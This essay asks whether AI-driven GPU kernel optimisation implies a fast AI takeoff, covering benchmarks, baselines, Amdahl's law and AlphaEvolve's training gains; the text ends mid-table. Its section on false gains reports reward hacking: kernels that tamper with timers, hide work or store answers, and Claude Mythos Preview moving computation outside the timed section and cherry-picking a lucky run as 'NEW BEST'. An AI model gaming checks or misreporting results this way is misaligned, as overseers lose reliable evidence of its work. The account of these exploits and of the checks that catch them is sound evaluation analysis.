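# Does AI-driven kernel optimisation imply a fast takeoff?

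## Kernels, software speed-ups and the argument for a fast takeoff

AI-driven kernel optimisation is the use of AI systems to rewrite kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs) and other AI chips. Each kernel handles one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and training a new model consists largely of running kernels repeatedly. An AI system that speeds up kernels therefore speeds up AI development, and this process might repeat, with a better model doing the work each time. Some people see the recent results as the start of runaway self-improvement and expect a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within about a year or less.

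Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tests each new model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model. The new model has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times over the starting code in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The test covers training code in general rather than kernels alone, and starting code that can be made 52 times faster had a lot of room for improvement. The code behind a leading company's largest training runs presumably has much less, since specialists have already spent years tuning it.

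### What a kernel is

The word "kernel" comes from GPU programming, where it means a function that an application runs on the GPU. The name is used "for historical reasons", according to *Programming Model*, part of NVIDIA's guide for programmers. The application starts on an ordinary processor and launches kernels on the GPU as it needs them. Each launch starts many threads, often millions, which all run the same code on different pieces of the data. In a matrix multiplication, for instance, each group of threads can compute one patch of the answer.

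How long a kernel takes depends on the movement of data as well as on the arithmetic. A GPU holds most of its data in a large main memory and has a small amount of much faster memory next to its arithmetic units. If a kernel fetches data inefficiently, those units sit idle. A human or AI writing a kernel can often get the same answer sooner by changing the order of the work or keeping data close to the units that need it. Another method is fusion, which merges neighbouring kernels so that the result of one doesn't have to be written to main memory and read back before the next can use it. FlashAttention is a well-known example. Attention is the step in which a language model relates each token (a word or piece of a word) to the ones before it, and it takes two matrix multiplications with a normalising operation between them. FlashAttention does all of this in a single kernel, as Dürrmeier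 and Lerner (2026) explain in *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts*.

A language model is a stack of nearly identical blocks, and each block runs as a sequence of kernels. Dürrmeier and Lerner counted the kernels per block during text generation and found 13 in GPT-2, 17 in GPT-3 and 21 in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. GPT-3 has 96 blocks, so it runs about 1,600 kernels for every token it generates.

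In each step of training, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, a second pass works backwards through the blocks to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and a program called the optimizer adjusts the parameters. A training run repeats this step a vast number of times, on many chips at once. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, profiled the training of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a mid-sized open model, kernel by kernel. Matrix multiplication and attention took 64.4% of the running time, the optimizer 18.2%, and smaller operations such as normalisation 16.1%. A benchmark times a kernel on its own, so its score doesn't show whether a threefold speed-up would apply to half of a training run or to a hundredth of it.

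### Where the compute goes

Compute means processing power, or the number of arithmetic operations that a company uses to train, run or experiment with models. Running a finished model is called inference. Companies do it for paying users and, increasingly, for their own engineers, who hand research tasks to AI agents.

The rest is research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, find that most of this compute goes to exploration rather than to the one enormous training run that most people picture. Before the final run that produces a released model, companies try out ideas at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research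 and development compute in 2024. The other 90% was experimental compute, if that includes all training that did not directly affect the weights of a public product.

Faster kernels can help research by shortening the final run, by letting a company fit more experiments onto the same chips, and by reducing the chip time needed for inference, so that more copies of an AI agent can work on research at once. On these figures, fitting in more experiments offers a larger gain than shortening the final run. However, Epoch AI notes that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. Faster kernels don't reduce that idle time, which limits how much they can speed up experiments.

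### Faster code, better algorithms, better models

Reports of AI "making AI more efficient" tend to run together three gains that behave quite differently.

A faster kernel does the same arithmetic in less time, so training produces the same model sooner or for less money.

A better training algorithm needs less arithmetic for the same capability. The gain might come from a new model design, a better optimizer or better training data. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so it doubles when a new method needs half as many operations. Cunningham and colleagues offer one simple way to track it, the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 did in 2019. Algorithmic progress cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Because this measure counts hours rather than operations,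 it may also include some gains from faster kernels, which are easy to confuse with algorithmic gains.

Effective compute puts both on one scale:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Kernels affect the first factor. Suppose a company's chips deliver 40% of their theoretical peak during a training run, and better kernels raise that to 44%. The company then gets 10% more operations in the same number of days, and so 10% more effective compute. A new algorithm that halves the arithmetic would double effective compute on the same chips with the old kernels. The two gains multiply, but kernels have less room to improve because no kernel can push a chip past 100% of its peak.

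The third kind of gain is a more capable model, which can do work that its predecessor could not. The other two gains don't produce one automatically. The company has to use what it saved for a larger training run or for experiments that find something better.

Capability is usually measured below by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculates the index by combining scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number, which is higher for models that do better on harder benchmarks. It sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and makes no assumptions about how capability relates to compute or release date. A high score does not mean that a model is competent at a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch's own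 work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

### Good's argument and its descendants

The argument for a fast takeoff is much older than AI-written kernels. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

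Good did not spell out the repetition his argument needs. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the first machine must build a second, the second a third, and so on, each better at AI research than the last. The improvements also must not get smaller. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers made this premise explicit as a "proportionality thesis", which Cunningham (2026) quotes in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This is a substantial assumption, and Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's "unquestionably" because of it. Even if research is fully automated, the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some scarce input slows the loop.

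The kernel version of the argument starts from a narrower ability than Good's did. Good assumed a machine that was better than people at everything, and therefore at design. An AI system that writes excellent kernels is better than many experts at one activity, but it may not be good at the rest of AI research. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose.

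This debate is confusing partly because "fast takeoff" has had more than one meaning. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and as fast otherwise. The definition used here concerns the capability of AI systems, which could in principle rise sharply inside a company for some time before affecting world output.

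"Recursive self-improvement" is used even more loosely. In May 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used it for AI "contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", and Anthropic said it was already seeing signs of this. A month later Anthropic defined it as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and added that "we are not there yet". The same models therefore meet the first definition but not the second. According to METR, which evaluates AI models, others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, while *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* extends it to cases where humans still do almost all the work and the gains quickly fizzle out. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that the labels used by researchers who build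 such systems, such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve", also lump together "fundamentally different ambitions".

It is safer to use "recursive self-improvement" in the broad sense, to mean that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more, without assuming that growth accelerates. Faster kernels already count as recursive self-improvement in this sense, but that does not imply a takeoff. The important question is whether progress would keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as chips or researchers. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, and they base their analysis on it to avoid the confusion around "recursive self-improvement".

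### From kernels to takeoff in five links

Stated in full, the inference from faster kernels to a fast takeoff runs as follows:

1. AI systems speed up kernels.
2. Faster kernels make training or research cheaper.
3. Cheaper research yields a more capable model.
4. That model finds further gains at least as large.
5. Nothing outside software slows the cycle.

All five have to hold for kernels to drive a fast takeoff. If one fails, a fast takeoff may still happen by another route, and kernel-writing might even be early evidence of more general research ability.

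The first link is the easiest to test because a kernel has a known correct output and a running time that can be measured. An AI system can therefore test and revise a kernel thousands of times without asking anyone. Most research is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making inference faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing new model architectures. Success with kernels may therefore overstate what the same system can do elsewhere, which is a reason for caution about the other links.

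In link 2, how much cheaper a run becomes depends on the share of its time that the kernels took before they were improved. In link 3, a cheaper run yields a better model only if the company reinvests what it saves, and it could instead keep the money or serve more customers.

The argument for a fast takeoff depends mostly on link 4. Without it, AI-written kernels are a useful one-off improvement, of the kind human engineers have produced for years. The condition is also stricter than it sounds, because the code a more capable model starts from already includes the easy kernel gains. The model must find harder ones or turn to better algorithms, which may require different skills. Economists express the condition in terms of elasticities, whose product around the loop must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. Equal percentage gains in rounds of equal length would give only steady exponential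 growth, so for the takeoff to speed up, the percentage gains must grow or the rounds must get shorter.

Link 5 concerns limits outside software. A better kernel gets more work out of a chip, but it doesn't provide more chips or the electricity to run them, and some experiments take weeks however clever the model that designed them.

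## How AI systems write faster kernels, and the gains they report

The argument first requires that AI systems speed up kernels. There is little doubt that they do, but it is harder to say by how much. Published speed-ups range from a few per cent to more than a thousandfold, and much of that spread comes from each team's choice of baseline code.

### The search loop

Nearly all of these systems work by search. A language model writes a kernel, a test program times it on a real chip, and the model tries again. An early example is AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025. It keeps a database of programs, picks promising ones and prompts a model to change them. Google has used it on a kernel that helps to train its Gemini models. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a current system of the same kind, which ran at Amazon on 235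 kernel problems, with more than a thousand agents working at once at its peak.

Each search starts from a specification, which is a short program in PyTorch (a standard library for building AI models) that computes the right answer without much attempt at speed. It comes with a list of input sizes, usually 16, because a kernel that is fast on one short text may be slow on a batch of 64 long ones. The agents get no expert kernel to copy, but they can search the web, and the model behind them was trained on a lot of public code.

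A controller, itself a language model, then gives an agent an existing kernel (the parent) and one change to try. The agent edits the code, compiles it and fixes errors until the kernel gives the right answer for one input size. The median finished kernel has about 7,000 lines, so a person can't check kernels as fast as the agents write them.

The search therefore relies on an automatic correctness test that runs outside the model. A program runs the new kernel and the PyTorch version on the same inputs, at every size, and checks that the outputs agree within a tolerance. The tolerance is needed because harmless changes, such as adding numbers in a different order, alter the rounding. A kernel that fails at any size is rejected.

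The test program then times the kernel on a GPU that is running nothing else, with 10 warm-up runs followed by 50 timed runs. Before each run, it clears the GPU's cache and makes fresh copies of the inputs, so that data left over from one run can't speed up the next.

The kernel, its timings and a link to its parent then go into an archive. The agents keep no memory between sessions, so the archive holds everything the search has learned, including which correct kernels turned out slow. A slow kernel can still lead to a faster one. On one problem, a layer of a language model that uses 4-bit numbers, the controller took a kernel that ran 9.71 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline and told an agent to rewrite its attention step for newer hardware instructions. The speed-up fell to 1.52 times. The next agent found that data was overflowing from the chip's fastest memory and raised the speed-up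 to 7.10. A third moved the new attention step into the best kernel found so far and reached 13.97. Descendants of that kernel eventually reached 27.36. The best kernel without the slow rewrite in its ancestry reached 24.87, so the rewrite eventually led to a gain of about 10%.

### What limits the search

The last step of the loop is to choose the next parent. Many search programs do this with a formula, and Qu and colleagues tested their controller against one. It gives each kernel in the archive a priority:

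priority = speed-up / best speed-up so far + 0.7 × √(ln(N + 1) / (c + 1))

Here N is the number of kernels in the archive and c is the number that agents have derived directly from the kernel being scored. Priority rises with a kernel's speed-up and, through the square root, falls as c grows. Suppose the archive holds 100 kernels. The fastest, from which agents have derived ten others, has a priority of 1.45. A kernel half as fast that no agent has tried to improve has a priority of 2.00, so the program would work on the slower one.

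Each method had 24 hours per problem. The controller found the faster kernel on 35 of 38 problems, and its kernels ran about 14% faster on average. Its advantage came from making 2.4 times as many correct attempts in that time, not from choosing better parents. It made more attempts partly because the formula-driven program left some agents idle. Over the same number of attempts, the controller did better on 15 problems and worse on 23.

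The number of attempts depended in turn on access to the chips. At one point early on, agents had claimed every GPU and about five more requests were waiting for each, but the GPUs were only about 13% busy because agents held them while a CPU compiled the code. Amazon's team changed the system so that agents no longer held GPUs during compilation, and made several other changes at the same time. After that, the search tested 3.6 times as many kernels per hour on the same GPUs. Qu and colleagues conclude that the speed of reliable measurement limits such a search, however many agents it has. This is plausible, but they inferred it from episodes like this one and never varied the number of agents to check.

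If that is right, adding AI workers does little for kernel search unless someone also adds chips to test on. A better model could still help by getting more out of each attempt, but the evidence on this is limited. In a trial on four problems, Claude, OpenAI's Codex and a mixture of models all finished within about 3% of each other. In a longer test on 38 problems, with the controller in charge, Claude beat Codex on 31. Giving agents more expert guidance, by requiring them to consult reference material that had been optional, made no measurable difference, and the final kernels were if anything slightly slower.

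The system that Qu and colleagues call "self-improving" improves its stock of kernels, but the model that did all the work, Claude Opus 5.5, did not change during the run. Other teams also train the model. Kernel-Smith, another 2026 system, uses records of earlier searches as training data, so its successes at writing kernels make the model better at writing them. However, the strongest results so far on NVIDIA's newest generation of chips have come from searches with a fixed model.

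### How SOL-ExecBench scores a kernel

The 235 problems make up SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark from NVIDIA. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, drew most of them from 124 real AI models, and 46 concern the backward pass of training. "SOL" stands for "speed of light", which is what chip engineers call the shortest running time that the hardware allows. Lin and colleagues estimate it by counting the arithmetic operations and the bytes that a kernel can't avoid:

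T_SOL = the larger of (operations / peak arithmetic rate) and (bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

A kernel can't finish before the chip has done the arithmetic, or before the data has arrived, so whichever takes longer sets the limit. The score then relates the kernel's own time, T_k, to this limit and to the time of a baseline, T_b:

score = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one at the hardware limit scores 1. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a kernel that takes 75 scores 50 / (25 + 50), or 0.67.

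The benchmark uses this score because you can't tell from a speed-up alone how much faster a kernel could still get. A kernel could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take ten times longer than the hardware limit. When Lin and colleagues ran their own agents on the problems, a kernel's speed-up over plain PyTorch had almost no correlation with its distance from that limit (r = 0.10).

By 11 November 2026 CompoundingKernel ranked first on the three SOL-ExecBench leaderboards that its developers had entered, which cover 209 of the benchmark's 235 problems. NVIDIA's site timed its kernels at 4.40 times faster than NVIDIA's baseline on average. This figure is a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very large speedups, and the median was 3.78. The largest speedup was 1,062 times, and two kernels were slower than the baseline. People helped the system's ranking by choosing which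 kernels to submit and by moving agents towards problems where the system was close behind the leader. The agents never saw an official score. Amazon has not published timings for the other 26 problems, which come from software for serving models to users.

### Better training as well as better kernels

The same kind of loop works on more than kernels. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, which the start-up Recursive published on 11 June 2026, reports records on three benchmarks, and only one of them consists of kernels.

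On SOL-ExecBench, Recursive's system raised the best mean score from 0.699 to 0.754, which Recursive describes as an 18% reduction in the gap to the hardware limit. The corresponding speed-up depends on how far a problem's baseline is from that limit. On the two largest groups of problems, a perfect kernel would be about ten times faster than the baseline. For those problems, a rise from 0.699 to 0.754 cuts a kernel's running time from 49% of the baseline's to 39%, which makes it about 1.24 times as fast as the previous best. In his talk *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026), the head of Recursive, said that the search took a couple of days and that nobody on the team had made a career of writing kernels.

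Progress on the benchmark was quick during 2026. In April, Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, described a multi-agent system that Socher lists at 0.564, not far above the baseline. On the 209 problems that CompoundingKernel entered, Recursive's June scores average 0.753 and CompoundingKernel's November scores average 0.835. That closes a third of the remaining gap to a score of 1 in five months, assuming that NVIDIA did not change the baseline in between.

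The NanoChat task is to train the best small language model possible in five minutes on one GPU. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Several dozen people, with hundreds of AI agents, had already reached 0.9372. Recursive's system reached 0.9109. To match an earlier reference result, their best solution needed about 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's. One of the largest gains came from a better algorithm rather than a faster kernel, which gave the model information about neighbouring pairs and triples of tokens with little extra computation.

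The NanoGPT speedrun is a race to train a small model to a fixed quality on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Recursive's system cut the record time by 2.8%, from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. People had already set 83 records on this benchmark.

These two results show that automated search can find better algorithms, which AI systems will need once the easy kernel gains run out. However, Recursive chose all three benchmarks partly for their "tight feedback loops", and few experiments in AI research take five minutes or less. It is also unclear how well such discoveries carry over to large models. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs of AI agents on a variant of the speedrun, and the company has no "strong conviction" that methods from this kind of contest scale up. Socher does not regard his own results as full recursive self-improvement, because the system improved small,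 separate models rather than itself.

### The 399-fold and 52-fold speed-ups

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published with the model in April, reports much larger gains. In two of its tests, the model has to make code run faster. One uses a kernel, and the other uses the small-model training code on which Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025. All the figures below are relative to the starting code of each test.

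| | Kernel task, best run | Training code, average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 252× | 17× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190× | 34× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399× | 52× |
| Skilled human (estimate) | 4× in 1 hour, 200× in 8 hours, 300× in 40 hours | 4× in 4 to 8 hours |

On the kernel task, Anthropic estimates that a person would reach a speedup of 200 times in a working day and 300 times in a working week. The model's best kernel, at 399 times, is therefore about a third faster than what a week of skilled work would produce. That is still impressive, especially if the model needed much less than a week. It is far from the hundredfold advantage implied by comparing 399 with the 4 times that a human reaches in four to eight hours, because that human figure is for the training code.

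The kernel scores are also a poor guide to how good each model is. Claude Opus 4.5 beat its successor, Opus 4.6. But when Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 an experimental scaffold (the software that runs a model's tools and organises its attempts), it reached a 427-fold speedup, more than Mythos Preview. These are also the best runs on a single task, so luck may have affected the scores.

The training-code results are more informative because they are averages and rise steadily from model to model. But they aren't evidence about GPU kernels because, according to Prime Intellect, the test runs on ordinary processors (CPUs).

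Anthropic now puts little weight on either test. It designed them to rule out dangerous levels of skill at AI research, reasoning that a model that failed them could not be speeding up research much. Its recent models pass, so the tests can no longer rule this out. Mythos Preview passed, but Anthropic judged that it did not seem close to replacing research staff, particularly senior ones.

### Why a slow baseline inflates a speed-up

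A skilled person can make the code in Anthropic's kernel task 200 times faster in a day. No one could do that to code an expert had already tuned, so the starting code must be extremely slow. Any speed-up depends partly on how slow the starting code was, and the developer of the new kernel often chooses that code.

Take an invented example. A new kernel runs in 80 microseconds, on a problem where the hardware limit is 50.

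| Baseline | Running time of baseline | Speed-up of the new kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Naive code | 4,000 microseconds | 50× |
| The same code after automatic compilation | 200 microseconds | 2.5× |
| Expert's kernel | 100 microseconds | 1.25× |

The three speed-ups describe the same kernel on the same chip. A company that was already using the expert's version would gain 25%.

Real kernels show the same effect. On Amazon's GPUs, the CompoundingKernel results were 11.2 times faster than torch.compile, the automatic optimiser that comes with PyTorch. The same kernels on the same GPUs were only 5.30 times faster than NVIDIA's baseline, which is about twice as fast as torch.compile. The 5.30 figure is still too high, because Amazon let its chips run at up to 1,965 MHz, while the published baseline times come from chips that NVIDIA holds at 1,500 MHz. Correcting for this lowers the figure to 4.47.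 Together, the change of baseline and the clock-speed correction reduce the reported speedup by a factor of 2.5.

The speed-up might shrink again against code written by experts. NVIDIA had AI agents optimise each problem to produce its baseline, but allowed them only PyTorch and standard Python packages. AI companies run hand-tuned kernels for their most important operations, and a speed-up over PyTorch doesn't show how much faster an agent could make those.

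Even for a single system, the reported speed-up depends on the baseline. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* produced kernels 2.02 times faster than those from its earlier versions, but only 1.56 times faster than PyTorch's default compilation. Some benchmarks also leave more room for improvement than others. According to *SOLAR* (2026), which describes the tool that calculates NVIDIA's hardware limits, plain PyTorch takes 4.3 times longer than the limit on the single operations in KernelBench, an older and widely used benchmark, and 54.6 times longer on the complete models. A tenfold average speed-up would therefore be impossible on the single operations, but would still be far from the limit on the complete models.

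The most telling comparison above is between the NanoGPT speedrun and Anthropic's test, which both involve making the training of a small language model faster. The tasks and hardware differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gain was 52-fold on Anthropic's test and 2.8% for a strong automated system on the speedrun, where people had already set 83 records. A leading company's training code probably resembles the speedrun more closely.

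### False gains and the checks that catch them

Some reported speed-ups are not real. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that wrote kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs. Some of its kernels appeared to be 100 times faster than the originals. An X user soon pointed out that the system had exploited the evaluation script. A kernel could reuse memory that still held the correct answer from the reference program, and pass the test without doing the work. Sakana later built a stricter benchmark.

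AI developers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score in a way the test's designers did not intend. Search makes this likely, because a process that tries thousands of variants and keeps whatever scores best will also keep variants that exploit a gap in the test. When Lin and colleagues ran their agents on SOL-ExecBench, their checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5% of the total), most of which used one of four methods.

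| Exploit | Rejected kernels | How it fakes a speed-up | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | The kernel calculates with 16-bit numbers where the task requires 32-bit ones, then converts the answer | Stricter tolerances |
| Tampering with the clock | 134 | The code replaces the function that measures time | A check that the timing functions are unchanged |
| Hidden work | 100 | The GPU does the work in a separate queue that the timer doesn't cover | A ban on extra queues |
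| Stored answers | 67 | The code saves the answer during the correctness test and returns it during timing | New inputs and memory addresses for each run |

Comparing results with the hardware limit can also expose false gains. Cursor notes that the benchmark throws out results in which a kernel appears to run faster than the chip can. This catches only extreme cases, because a false gain within that limit looks just like a real one.

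New exploits also keep appearing. In the 52-fold test on training code, Claude Mythos Preview moved all the relevant computation into a function that the program called outside the timed section, so the timed section only had to look up the answer. Anthropic had not seen this in its earlier models. It excluded the affected runs from the published average, and people checked the highest-scoring runs by hand.

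A subtler problem arose in Anthropic's internal use of the same model, when someone asked it to make a piece of code faster. When it had no improvements left, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. In its notes it put the typical time at about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded a run of 7.473 as "NEW BEST". The measurements were all real, so searching the code for cheating would find nothing. Fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting the median would prevent this bias. It was only 1.4% here, which hardly matters for a fourfold speed-up but would be half of a gain like the one on NanoGPT.

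Kernels can also be fast because they are wrong on inputs that the benchmark doesn't include, so Qu and colleagues rerun their best kernels on other sizes and on extreme values. On one problem, the leading kernel ran at 5.73 times the baseline's speed and passed the official test, but it failed on some of the extra sizes because its rounding errors grew with the length of the calculation. The repaired version ran at 4.17 times the baseline's speed, and the search later raised that to 15.20 times. On another problem, they replaced a kernel that ran at 1.62 times the baseline's speed with a correct one that was slower than the baseline.

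Stricter tests can turn a reported speedup into a slowdown. Qu and colleagues cite *KernelBench-Verified*, a 2026 re-evaluation in which such tests cut the best model's average from 1.43 times the speed of PyTorch to 0.88. Their own results have held up better, since NVIDIA's site accepted a kernel as correct for every problem. But they have not formally proved their kernels correct, and the best proof tool that they found could handle only about 16% of the problems.

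### Which gains have reached production

A faster kernel benefits a company only once it replaces the one in use, and there is much less evidence about such replacements than about benchmark results. Google's use of AlphaEvolve in training Gemini is the best-known case. Chip and software companies are now building tools for the same purpose. AMD's *GEAK v4* (2026) describes agents that look for bottlenecks in a running system for serving language models and rewrite the kernels responsible. In July AMD wrote that kernel agents were "moving from research prototypes into practical performance engineering tools". AMD has an obvious interest in such agents, as its GPUs compete with NVIDIA's and have had fewer engineers writing kernels for them.

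Production use may also bring gains that benchmarks don't measure. Expert time is scarce, so engineers write one kernel and use it for many models and input sizes. Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* suggests that a model with a billion parameters need not share a kernel with one a thousand times larger if agents can write a separate kernel for each. Its system, Proteus, specialises kernels for the input sizes that come up while a model is running. This can help even if no kernel beats the best human work, because much of the gain would come from cases that no expert had time to optimise.

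Qu and colleagues have not yet put CompoundingKernel's kernels into software that serves models to users. They plan to do so and measure the difference. They expect a smaller gain than on their benchmarks, because that software already uses well-tuned kernels.

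## From a faster kernel to a faster training run

Even a very large kernel speed-up barely shortens a training run if the kernel takes up little of the run's time. This is Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented in 1967.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a run takes T hours and one kernel accounts for a share f of that time. Engineers make the kernel s times faster. The rest of the run still takes (1 − f)T hours, and the kernel now takes fT/s. The speed-up of the run is the old time divided by the new:

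speed-up of the run = T / ((1 − f)T + fT/s) = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up of the run cannot exceed 1/(1 − f). If a kernel takes 10% of the time, doubling its speed makes the run 1.05 times as fast, and reducing its time to zero would make the run 1.11 times as fast. The largest speed-up on CompoundingKernel's leaderboards was 1,062 times, which would make a run about 1% faster if the kernel took 1% of the run's time.

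Measurements fit the law well. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards, and one step calculates how much credit each earlier action deserves. *rl-triton* (2026) describes faster kernels for that step. When the step took 2.2% of each training update's time, the kernels made updates about 1.02 times as fast. With a very small model, the step took 10–15% of the time, and updates became 1.11 to 1.16 times as fast. The law's limits for those shares are 1.11 and 1.18.

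You can also use the formula in reverse to estimate a kernel's share of the running time. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) reports a kernel for DeepSeek-v3.2 that was about 1.36 times faster when timed alone, while the whole model's throughput rose by 1.85% to 3.00%. The kernel must therefore have taken roughly 7–11% of the running time.

The formula assumes that kernels run one after another and don't affect each other. In real systems, chips exchange data while they calculate, and a task that is sped up may just wait for another. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents against the kernels that production software already uses for inference. Kernels that ran 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast made complete models run at most 1.25 times as fast.

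Some teams report much larger speedups. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM4LLM* that their system made inference 3.91 times faster on NVIDIA A100 chips and 6.98 times faster on H100s, averaged over ten workloads. By Amdahl's law, a 6.98-fold speedup requires speeding up code that took at least 86% of the original running time. That is plausible if the starting code was poorly tuned. The system starts from whatever inference script a user gives it, which may be much slower than the software AI companies run.

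### What AlphaEvolve's 1% implies

The best public evidence on training comes from AlphaEvolve, because Google DeepMind published both the kernel's speed-up and its effect on Gemini's training. The kernel multiplies matrices on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. It cuts each large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices' shapes and the chip's memory. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing the size.

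AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule without changing the arithmetic. Google collected real input shapes from the kernel's users, gave AlphaEvolve half to work on, and kept the other half for testing. The *AlphaEvolve* white paper reports that the kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the experts' rule, and that the new rule cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%.

If 23% faster means s = 1.23, the kernel's share of the training time follows from the time saved:

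0.01 = f × (1 − 1/1.23) = f × 0.187, so f ≈ 0.0535

The kernel took about 5.3% of the run. Even an infinitely fast version would speed up the run by only about 5.7% (1/(1 − 0.0535) ≈ 1.057). AlphaEvolve has already achieved about a sixth of that gain.

With rounding, "1%" could mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. The kernel's share would then be between 2.7% and 8.0%, and the most anyone could gain by speeding it up would be between 2.7% and 8.7%.

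A bigger uncertainty is that Google's 23% is a mean over input shapes, and the shapes that take up most of Gemini's training may have gained less. If the kernel took 30% of the run, a gain of only 3.4% on the shapes used in training would produce the same 1% saving, and an infinitely fast kernel would make the run 1.43 times as fast. A share that large is plausible, since matrix multiplication and attention together took 64.4% of the time in the training run that Agarwal and colleagues profiled. Google has not published the kernel's share of training time, so the 5.7% ceiling is an inference from two published numbers. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, found Google's production gains impressive but wrote that there was too little information to evaluate them in depth. The measured 1% saving doesn't depend on the kernel's share or on how the 23% was averaged.

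### What Google's other figures measure

*AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement accompanying the white paper, gives several more percentages, which are easy to confuse because each has a different denominator.

| Gain | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|
| 23% | Speed of one matrix multiplication kernel, averaged over input shapes |
| 1% | Gemini's total training time |
| 32% ("up to 32.5%" in the announcement) | Speed of a FlashAttention kernel, in one configuration that a model uses for inference on GPUs |
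| 15% (white paper only) | Speed of the code that prepares that kernel's inputs and processes its outputs |
| 0.7% | All of Google's computing resources |

The FlashAttention result has no published end-to-end figure. If attention took a fifth of inference time, a 32% faster kernel would make inference about 5% faster.

The 0.7% comes from a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, not from a faster kernel. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if its processors are idle, and the new rule leaves less capacity stranded in this way. The 0.7% saving may free more compute than the 1% saving. If training Gemini took a tenth of Google's compute, saving 1% of that would free only 0.1% of the total.

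Google has not published a larger training gain since. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) repeated the 23%, 1% and 0.7% figures in December 2025. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2026), an update published in May, also reports a 20% cut in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage and a cut of nearly 9% in the storage that software takes up. It says AlphaEvolve has become a regular tool for designing TPUs, but gives no new figure for training Gemini. Google may have kept later gains private, so this is weak evidence that the gains stopped.

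Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that the search went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. It found "deep architectural rewrites", so the gain came at least partly from changing the model rather than running the same arithmetic faster. The result still shows that a twofold gain on a whole training run is possible, at least at a company that doesn't specialise in training models.

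### What a speed-up is worth in days

A 1% saving is easier to judge next to the progress that AI companies make anyway. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it grows by about 0.3% a day, so a 1% gain is worth a little over three days. In general, if r is the speed-up of the run and g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year:

days of progress = 365 × ln(r) / ln(g)

Estimates of g vary, so the table shows the result for three values: 2.5, 3 and 6.

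| Speed-up of the whole run | g = 2.5 | g = 3 | g = 6 |
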